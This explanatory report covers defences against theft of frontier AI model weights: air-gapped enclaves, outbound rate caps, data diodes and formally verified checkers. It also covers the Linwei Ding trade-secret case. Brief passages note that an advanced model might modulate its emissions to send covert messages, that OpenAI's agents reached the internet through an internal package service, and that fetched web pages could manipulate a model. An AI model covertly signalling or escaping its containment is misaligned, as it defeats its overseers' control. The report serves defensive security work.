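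The draft is mainly for a developer whose AI is close to doing AI research without human help. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of such a model to come increasingly from work inside the company rather than from sales to customers. That makes it more realistic to run the model on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. The company could not offer a public chatbot from this network, so it would have to serve customers elsewhere, with models it considers less dangerous.

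The network can span several sites, such as two data centres and an office in San Francisco. Two devices from different manufacturers encrypt the traffic between sites, so a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic. All the equipment must be in "Red Zones", rooms modelled on those where US intelligence agencies handle secrets. Red Zones have no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and no windows unless safety codes require them. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and only staff in the highest of five clearance tiers may enter without an escort.

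The weight enclaves are smaller isolated networks inside this one. They contain the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. Training, fine-tuning, answering questions and studying the model's internal workings all take place there, while less dangerous models and other research stay outside the enclaves. Each enclave is in a single building, and no cable may connect one enclave directly to another. A thief would therefore have to get the weights through a capped link out of the enclave and then across the air gap around the whole network.

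### Only tested code in the enclave

NIST's CM-7(5) requires an organisation to identify its authorised programs, block all others and review the list regularly. The draft applies this rule to the weight enclaves. All code must pass testing suited to attacks by a state and receive a cryptographic signature before it enters.

The draft also bans interactive coding environments, such as Jupyter notebooks, from the enclaves. These tools let a researcher write and run Python a few lines at a time. The ban addresses the interpreter gap in ordinary allowlists, because an approved interpreter is much less useful to an intruder who cannot give it a new script. NIST's notes support the same approach, pointing out that an organisation can apply its allowlist to scripts, libraries and drivers as well as whole programs.

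Suppose a researcher wants to measure activity inside the frontier model. They write the code in the outer network, try it on a less sensitive model and submit it for testing and signing. The code then runs in the enclave and sends back a summary. If the summary shows that the code measured the wrong layer, the researcher has to fix the code and repeat the process, whereas in a notebook the correction would take seconds.

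The outer network has looser rules so that most research can continue at a reasonable speed. AI models may write and run experiments there without full human review if the experiments run in confined machines with few privileges. A frontier model in the enclave can therefore design an experiment, which then runs on the outer network.

### The cap on outbound data

NIST's version of SC-7(10) requires an organisation to prevent the removal of data and to test regularly whether someone could remove it. NIST mentions many methods, including traffic analysis and disconnecting unneeded links, but lets the organisation choose among them. Thiergart and colleagues specifically require hardware that limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave, with a cap low enough to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected".

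That goal is more ambitious than Anthropic's, whose network-level limits are meant to slow a thief until someone notices. The draft also requires monitoring for unusual traffic and hidden data, but only as a supplement to the cap.

As in Greenblatt's proposal, the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. Where they aren't, the draft says a developer needs other controls but doesn't name them. To reduce the output, it suggests some of the same measures as Greenblatt, such as keeping the model's reasoning inside and sending out only conclusions. The frontier model could also send out only a general plan for an experiment, for less capable models outside to carry out.

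Thiergart and colleagues list the size of the cap as an open question, and say it should depend on the model's size and on the attackers the developer expects. For a sense of scale, RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL5 allows 50 GB a month, which is about 19 kilobytes per second if spread evenly.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that a busy group of 72 AI chips running DeepSeek-R1, a large open model, needs to send roughly 1.4 megabytes of lightly compressed text per second, more than 70 times RAND's allowance. Under that limit, an enclave with a hundred such groups could send out only about one part in 7,000 of its text.

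This is impossible for a chatbot but may be tolerable for automated research. If an AI agent works through ten million tokens and reports its findings on a single page, that page is about 1/7,000 of the total. The draft's condition is plausible for its intended use, as long as people are content to read the conclusions and leave most of the working in the enclave.

### Training across several sites

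The cap is much harder to reconcile with training a model at several sites. In ordinary large-scale training, many copies of the model train on different data. After each step, they combine their gradients, the corrections each copy calculated. A gradient has one number for every parameter, so it is about as large as the weights. For DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters, Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate 1.3 TB per step, and a step might take ten seconds. A cap that allowed this would also let a thief copy the weights in seconds.

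Training inside one enclave avoids the problem because the gradients never cross the boundary. The draft requires staff to use encrypted disks to move data between enclaves when a transfer exceeds the cap. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across sites infeasible. They speculate that sites doing reinforcement learning could instead exchange gradients by disk once a day.

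Some training methods already exchange data less often. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested one called DiLoCo on a model with 8 billion parameters, using two servers. Each server trained alone for 500 steps before the two combined their results. The data sent between the servers fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, and the model continued to learn.

At ten seconds per step, a daily exchange would leave 8,640 steps between exchanges, about 17 times as many as in the test. One drive can easily hold 1.3 TB, so disk capacity is not an obstacle. It is not known how well a frontier model would learn with such long gaps.

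Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether anyone can secure a long-distance cable against the most capable states, even with two encryption devices. They have asked for evidence on this and for better ideas about training.

### Who worked on the draft, and the response

The draft's acknowledgments include Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, and Dane Stuckey, who leads information security at OpenAI. They also include former security chiefs of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. According to the draft, those listed do not necessarily endorse everything in it. Their involvement shows that the leading developers take the subject seriously, but it does not commit any developer to build an enclave.

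Thiergart and colleagues expected to revise the draft substantially and invited criticism. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no second version or detailed published critique. Some people doubt that companies will ever adopt these SL5 measures. One former security specialist predicted that no company would accept the isolation and supply-chain rules. In his experience, clients who asked for very high assurance usually settled for something much weaker once they heard what it required, and pretended it was equivalent.

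The draft could allow that to happen, because the company's own security chief can certify its Red Zones. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether this certification provides meaningful assurance, whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether suitable AI chips will be available in time.

### RAND's inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, proposes a data center that would run finished models to answer questions but not train them. RAND says developers could build it now with proven technology, although in its 2024 report it judged SL5 out of reach. The narrower purpose probably explains much of the difference, because a data center that only answers questions needs far fewer programs, connections and people.

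Comer, a RAND researcher, had presented what looks like the same project in March. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) started from the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps in a data centre's work, and removed every unnecessary step and feature. They then worked out what each remaining part must and must not do. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

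The building's main physical control is the data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. In a common type, an optical fibre connects a light source on the sending side to a light sensor on the receiving side. The receiver has no light source and the sender has no sensor, so software cannot reverse the link. *A One-Way Ticket to Computer Security* describes a cheap version that uses two Raspberry Pis, which are small computers. The one inside a protected network sends its logs over a serial wire to the one outside.

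Ordinary internet connections do not work over a diode because they need the receiver to confirm what has arrived. The sender has to use a one-way protocol instead. To guard against losses, the sender can transmit every message several times or add extra data that lets the receiver repair small errors. If a message still gets lost, the sender does not find out.

A service that answers questions needs data to travel both ways, so it needs at least two diodes. RAND combines diodes with strict partitions, which divide the system into sections that can exchange data only through defined routes. The following layout is a simplified illustration of the principle, not RAND's blueprint.

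1. A user types a question at a terminal outside. A computer there puts it into a fixed format with a request number, a length and the text.
2. The message crosses the inward diode.
3. An inbound checker, in a section without any weights, discards the message if the format is wrong. Otherwise, it passes the message on.
4. The section with the weights runs the model and produces an answer.
5. An outbound checker removes the model's reasoning, confirms that the answer has the right format and length, and matches it to an open request.
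6. The answer crosses the outward diode. A computer outside uses the request number to deliver it to the user.

This arrangement makes a remote attack harder because an intruder who takes over the inbound checker cannot get data back from it directly. The only outward link is in a different section. Until the intruder controls a route all the way to the outward diode, they have to prepare each stage of the attack without seeing the result of the last one. On an ordinary two-way connection, the first machine they broke into could send data straight back to them.

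The outward diode does not prevent theft by itself, because an intruder who controls the machine behind it can send the weights in the permitted direction. Owl Cyber Defense's *next gen high speed data diode solutions* (2025) advertises diodes that carry up to 100 gigabits per second, fast enough to send 1 TB in 80 seconds. The outward link therefore also needs a low rate cap. The inward link can be fast, which lets the operator load a new model quickly without giving a thief a fast way out.

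### What formal verification can prove

Security depends heavily on the small machines that decide what data may cross from one section to another. RAND wants engineers to verify them formally, which means proving mathematically that a design always follows its specification. Such a proof covers every possible message, not just the sample that testing can cover.

For example, suppose the outbound checker must never send more answers than it has received requests. Let *r* be the number of requests and *s* the number of answers sent. The rule is

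*s* ≤ *r*

Both numbers start at zero, so the rule holds at first. A new request raises *r* by one, which cannot break the rule. The checker sends an answer only when *s* is less than *r*, so the rule still holds after *s* rises by one. If no other operation changes either number, the rule always holds, whatever order the messages arrive in.

If the checker also limits each answer to 4,000 bytes, the proof produces a limit on volume:

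total bytes sent ≤ 4,000 × *r*

Sending 1 TB would take at least 250 million requests. An outside accomplice could submit many of these, so the operator would also need to cap the number of requests.

RAND says formal verification covers the protocols that sections use to communicate with each other, and it recommends formal methods for other components that need high assurance. Proving all of a normal AI company's software correct would be a far larger job. Nevo notes that leading AI labs can have up to billions of lines of code. RAND's design includes only the features it needs, which keeps the critical parts small enough to prove correct.

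A proof also depends on its assumptions. The physical chip may differ from the design, though RAND's method should reduce this risk because it runs from the first concept down to the circuits. The specification may also omit something important. Even a flawless checker that enforces format and length would pass a well-formed answer with pieces of the weights hidden in its wording.

### What the data centre gives up

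RAND says that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. Comer and Young chose a service that runs intermittently and whose users can tolerate delays. They also wanted very few people on site and tight restrictions on what anyone brings in.

These choices rule out many things customers expect of a chatbot. Because the software is fixed, the operator cannot quickly install a faster version or correct an error. With few people on site, failed chips may stay out of service longer. The model cannot browse the web from inside the building.

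Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a partial solution for web searches, though for a different kind of data centre. The model includes a structured search request in its answer. A computer outside runs the search and submits the results as a new question, which keeps the internet connection out of the building. But in RAND's type of data centre, each search would add another trip through both diodes, and the web pages could contain text meant to manipulate the model.

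RAND recommends its data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An intermittent service seems poorly suited to emergency response, so RAND may mean something like Nevo's earlier proposal, in which small inference-only facilities would house models in an emergency, if they turned out after training to need much better protection. Nevo wanted the US government to build such pilots first and full-scale SL5 data centres later, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

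The two 2026 designs therefore suit different customers. A government department that wants confidential answers from a finished model could use RAND's data centre, while a company still developing its model needs something closer to the SL5 draft, which has more complicated rules for code and research.

### Firewall rules, rate caps and diodes compared

| | Firewall rule | Hardware rate cap | Data diode |
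|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Destinations and types of traffic | Bytes per second | Direction |
| What a remote intruder can do | Change the rule with an administrator's rights, or go through an approved service | Use the allowance patiently, but not raise it | Send data in the permitted direction, but not reverse it |
| What someone on site can do | Change the settings or the cables | Replace the device or add another cable | Replace the device or add another cable |
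| How the owner changes it | A command | New equipment | New equipment |

The physical controls also stay in place if an employee changes a setting by mistake, though they can't correct a badly chosen cap or a diode installed backwards.

An inward diode might have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching the internet through Artifactory, the internal package service. A computer outside could have pushed a fixed collection of software packages into the test environment, and the agents could not have sent anything back. But the agents also could not have requested a package missing from the collection.

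Rate caps are better for links that have to carry data out. They limit approved answers and stolen files alike, so they still offer protection when the rules about what may leave contain mistakes. A firewall is still useful for restricting who receives the data.

### The remaining ways out

An intruder can still hide data in permitted answers or send it out using the cap's spare capacity. Both physical designs allow this because a model must send something out to be useful. Checks such as replaying answers can further reduce how much data an intruder gets out this way.

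A thief can also bypass the link by carrying out a disk. The SL5 draft requires large transfers to go by disk, so employees may regularly carry files as large as the weights. To reduce this risk, the draft relies on encryption and a requirement that two people, at least one from the highest clearance tier, authorise operations involving the weights. It suggests splitting the cryptographic secret between them so that neither could unlock the data alone. The two could still conspire, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that private companies have limited means of vetting people against a foreign intelligence service.

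Electronic equipment also gives off radio waves and other signals that can reveal the data inside. The draft requires shielded racks for systems in the enclaves that process the protected models. The shielding must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their original power. One reason for the racks is that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary these emissions to send messages.

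Perfect shielding may be unnecessary if the only concern is the weights. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, argues in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* that tolerating a small leak makes the defences much cheaper. It calculates that a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter would take over three years to leak at 5,000 bits per second. A 256-bit encryption key would leak in a twentieth of a second at that rate, so the argument does not extend to the keys that protect the weights.

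The limiting device itself may be defective or contain a backdoor. The draft calls for physical inspection of critical hardware, including with X-rays. Using two devices from different suppliers in series would also help. The draft requires this for the encryption devices between sites, and Lucid Computing suggests it for devices that limit traffic. Data passing through two limiters can go no faster than the slower one allows, so a thief would have to compromise both.

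Both caps fail if data can leave by another cable, such as one connected to the separate port that servers often have for remote maintenance. The air gap in the SL5 draft and the small number of connections in RAND's design make such a route easier to find, but someone still has to check for it.

### Devices that engineers have built or proposed

No one appears to have published tests of a device built specifically to put a physical limit on the theft of model weights. But engineers have built some related devices, several of them to check that an AI developer is not secretly training a new model. Training needs far more communication between servers than answering questions does, so a limit on that communication can block training while still letting the model answer questions.

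The closest example is a prototype by the engineering firm Amodo. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that it limits the bandwidth of each tray of servers with data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. Software on the server cannot directly control the limit, but the card is programmable, so an intruder who took over its management system might be able to raise it. The protection is therefore stronger than a setting on the server but weaker than a physically slow cable.

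Sarbakysh and Moskvin's own prototype measured traffic but did not cap it. They connected two servers with two Nvidia chips each and compared the traffic between them during several tasks. Training used 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. Answering text questions averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, and generating images peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second. They concluded that a limit of 1 megabyte per second would prevent the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time while allowing the other tasks.

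Loading the model onto the chips exceeded the limit. A cap meant to prevent theft can avoid this problem by applying only to outbound data. The test was also very small, with one image request every two seconds. A real service with hundreds of simultaneous users would need more bandwidth or more separate units.

Lucid Computing proposes to cap each rack of 72 chips at 1 gigabit per second. It had not yet built the system when it published the design, and the analysis behind the figure came from an AI research tool. The cap may be low enough to make training a very large new model uneconomic, but a thief could still send out 1 TB at that rate in little over two hours. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack produces only 1 to 2 megabytes of text per second, about a hundredth of the cap, so a developer worried about theft could choose a much lower limit.

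*Semi-Permeable Secure Air-Gap Technology*, from Delft University of Technology, describes a built and tested prototype of a gateway for isolated networks. The gateway uses an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task. In one test, it checked that each request followed a fixed format. The Ethernet port on its circuit board limited the prototype to 100 megabits per second. Its designers regarded this as a limitation and used simulations to show that the design could reach several gigabits per second, but a slow port would help protect weights by limiting how fast they could be copied out.

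On the forum Hacker News, a user called luiscosio, apparently the draft's co-author Luis Cosio, wrote that the SL5 Task Force was also prototyping ways to use a model through much slower links, such as serial cables, light or sound. He said this was not practical for today's models and was meant to explore how people might use far more dangerous ones. The group does not appear to have published results.

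The table shows how long it would take to send a 1 TB file, stored at 8 bits per parameter, at the speeds of these devices and proposals if the thief could use the whole link. The last column assumes the file is compressed about sevenfold, which would follow from the best results in Brown and colleagues' tests.

| Link or limit | Speed | Time to send 1 TB | Time after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
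| Owl Cyber Defense's fastest diode | 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Lucid Computing's proposed cap per rack | 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes |
| The Delft prototype | 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin's suggested limit | 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | 40 hours |
| RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL5, spread evenly | 19 kilobytes per second | 20 months | 3 months |
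| Serial cable at a common speed | 11.5 kilobytes per second | 2.8 years | 5 months |
| MIRI's example of a tolerable leak | 5 kilobits per second | 51 years | 7 years |

Only the last three would still delay a patient thief for months if the thief compressed the weights first. A serial cable at the speed in the table costs almost nothing and carries about 2,900 tokens of plain text per second, enough for roughly 500 people to read answers at the same time. To use the cable as a cap, a developer would have to prevent the server from switching it to a faster setting, for example by connecting it through a component that physically cannot transmit faster.

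## The theft of Google's AI trade secrets, and secrets too small for a volume limit

A serial cable that would take years to send out a set of model weights can send an eleven-page document in about three seconds. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand such documents in 2022 and 2023. He had permission to read them and could copy them without using a forbidden program.

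### The case against Linwei Ding

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential material to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued periodically until 2 May 2023. He used ordinary approved software on his work laptop. Prosecutors said his method helped him avoid immediate detection.

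The trade secrets covered the design of Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. They did not include model weights. The indictment cited more than 1,000 files. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives a later government figure of 1,255 documents, estimated at 14,000 pages.

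Google restricted these secrets to employees whose jobs involved them, logged file transfers, and ran a data loss prevention system, which monitored certain transfers in and out of the network. Software and human analysts searched the records for suspicious behaviour, such as an employee logging in from one place while their badge opened a door in another.

Ding still went undetected for a year and a half. Within a month of his first upload, a Chinese start-up was offering him a job as chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. He told Google about neither the offer nor the company. Google noticed a problem only in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. He told an investigator that he had wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. He did not mention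 the earlier files, and later that month he downloaded them to his own computer.

Around 29 December, three days after Ding resigned, Google learned that he had appeared as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched his network history and found the uploads, which had begun 19 months earlier. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China. Google's logs were detailed enough to reconstruct the theft, but no one searched them thoroughly until the company learned about the conference.

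The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft. Prosecutors later raised the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew that the crime would benefit a foreign government or a body connected to it. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts, the department announced in January 2026 in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*.

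Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions and upheld the seven for theft. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the evidence merely suggested that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The uploads charged as theft had ended months earlier.

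Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reported that he must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, though *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Ding was appealing his conviction in October, according to *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (MLex). That month the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

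### Why neither control would have stopped him

Allowlisting would have made no difference, because Ding needed only ordinary office programs. Santa, Google's allowlisting system for Macs, checks which program is starting but not what the user intends to do with it.

A restriction on where data could be sent would have been more relevant, but only if it distinguished Ding's personal Google Cloud account from Google's own accounts on the service.

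A limit on the servers that hold the weights would not have applied to Ding, because he sent the documents from a laptop. The same limit on every laptop would not have mattered either, because the files were too small. The 1,255 documents averaged about 11 pages. At 3 kilobytes per page of plain text, 300 of them come to about 10 megabytes (MB) and all of them to 42 MB. Diagrams and formatting make files larger, so the table also includes a generous estimate of 100 kilobytes per page. It compares these sizes with a 1 TB weights file under two limits: the refill rate of the token bucket from the earlier example, and RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL5, spread evenly over the month.

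| What leaves | Size | At 1 megabyte per second | At 50 GB a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 documents, plain text | 10 MB | 10 seconds | 9 minutes |
| All 1,255 documents, plain text | 42 MB | 42 seconds | 37 minutes |
| All 1,255 documents, with diagrams | 1.4 GB | 23 minutes | 20 hours |
| Model weights | 1 TB | 12 days | 20 months |

Ding also spread his uploads over almost a year, averaging about 4 MB a day even by the generous estimate. No alarm based on volume could distinguish this from an engineer's normal traffic. Even RAND's SL5 allowance permits about 17 million pages of plain text a month.

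The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A more careful insider might have avoided the December upload and the public appearance in Beijing.

Narrower access might have reduced what Ding could take. His job included writing software for GPUs, but three of the seven categories of trade secret concerned TPUs. Google could have withheld any TPU material his work didn't require, though engineers who make many kinds of hardware work together need to know a lot about each. Checking his past transfers right after the December alarm would have exposed the earlier theft about three weeks sooner, before he downloaded the files to his own computer.

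RAND's SL3 cap on outbound data covers people who run code on the weights, but not people who read documents. Anthropic's standard excludes insiders with standing access to the systems that process its weights.

### Secrets in code, documents and conversation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's work on weights to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Examples include a new model architecture, a way of cleaning training data, and a trick that makes a finished model run faster. The definition excludes computing hardware, and so Ding's chip designs, but it may cover some of the software designs he took.

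The researchers held a workshop with 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal such knowledge, most of which also apply to weights. The six new ones include watching someone's screen, drawing information out of employees in conversation, and learning it from former employees.

Unlike model weights, a valuable method may be tiny. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism at the centre of the transformer, the design behind most large language models. Workshop participants said an idea like that could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The report therefore concludes that methods lack a natural "size defense". Some methods are much harder to steal, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, but even that much code fits easily under any of the volume limits above.

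The experts were most concerned about people, especially employees who reveal too much in casual conversation or at conferences. They also thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems. An AI coding assistant with access to most of a company's code adds another risk, because it may show engineers details of projects they aren't supposed to know about.

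A conversation can also leak without crossing the company's network, so neither an allowlist nor an egress limit would stop someone from recording it and carrying the recorder out of the building. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that prosecutors have accused a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He has not been convicted.

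RAND's five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, assume the same attackers as the security levels for model weights. Each insight level includes the measures from the corresponding weight level and adds others.

| Level | Main additions for methods | Main measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Good ordinary security practice; from level 2, some division of knowledge between groups | Access control; from level 2, weights on servers only |
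| 3 | Formal classification of information, an insider-threat programme, separate network segments, checks on suppliers | Interfaces that resist copying, or a cap on users who run their own code |
| 4–5 | Isolated, shielded facilities for separate projects, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication | Strict allowlisting, hardware caps on outbound data and, at level 5, an isolated network or tamperproof devices |

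The main way to protect methods is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge their work requires. It becomes stricter from ISL2 upwards. It is meant to reduce the number of devices that hold a secret and the number of people who know all of it.

This disrupts researchers' work more than protecting weights does. A developer can put a weights file behind one narrow link and let most employees work as before. To protect a training method, it may have to stop teams from discussing their results, which is often how they improve the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting methods to hurt productivity more than protecting weights at the two highest levels, and think companies may need government help to reach those levels.

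A developer can protect its weights and its methods at different security levels. RAND gives the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 because it considers the weights the more likely target. Protecting the methods at a higher level than the weights would make little sense, since a thief who gets the weights can learn some of the methods from them.

### Passwords and encryption keys

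Encryption keys, passwords and access tokens are also far too small for a volume limit to stop. RAND's list of attacks includes using exposed credentials and stealing the secret material that a security system depends on.

If a company notices that a credential such as a password has been stolen, it can cancel and replace it within minutes. It has no similar remedy once a rival has learned its training method. Credentials that expire after an hour limit the damage even if nobody notices the theft. Special hardware can also use a key without revealing it, so a remote thief can't copy the key.

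A cap on outbound data can still protect encrypted weights after a thief steals the key, because the thief also needs the encrypted file, which is as large as the original. If every copy is behind the capped link, the transfer still takes months. But a thief can download a backup on an ordinary cloud server at full speed, so the cap protects against stolen keys only if it covers every copy of the weights, including encrypted ones.

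### Whether a volume limit is still worth having

The argument for the limit is that it protects the asset that is most expensive to reproduce and easiest to use. A thief with a frontier model's weights can run the model at once and adapt it to new purposes, whereas someone who steals a training method still has to train a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the method is useful only to people with enough computing power, data and skilled engineers, although a thief without these could sell it to someone who has them.

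However, stolen weights become outdated, while a stolen method can improve every model that its new owner trains afterwards. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some methods strategically more valuable than any single model. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and did much to make chatbots useful. A rival that had stolen this technique before it was published could have improved all its own models.

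According to the report, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival two years behind could cut its computing needs to an eighth by stealing and mastering all the methods it lacks. A training run that would have cost $200 million would then cost $25 million.

The rival would still need a lot of hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, but analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. RAND attributes DeepSeek's efficiency partly to better algorithms, and cites it to show how much good methods can save, not as a case of theft.

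Ding's case provides a little evidence that documents alone are not enough. Zhisuan wrote in a document about Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Yet Ding's lawyer told the jury that he "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). But a defence lawyer has a reason to say this, and a large company with its own chip designers might have made much better use of the same files.

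How much a volume limit helps therefore depends on who the likely thief is. Terrorists or ordinary criminals could not train a frontier model even with perfect instructions, but they could rent enough computers to run a stolen one, so a limit addresses most of the danger from them. It addresses much less of the danger from a state or a large company with its own data centres, which could use either the weights or the methods. If such a rival cannot get the weights out, it has more reason to recruit an engineer who knows how the developer made them.
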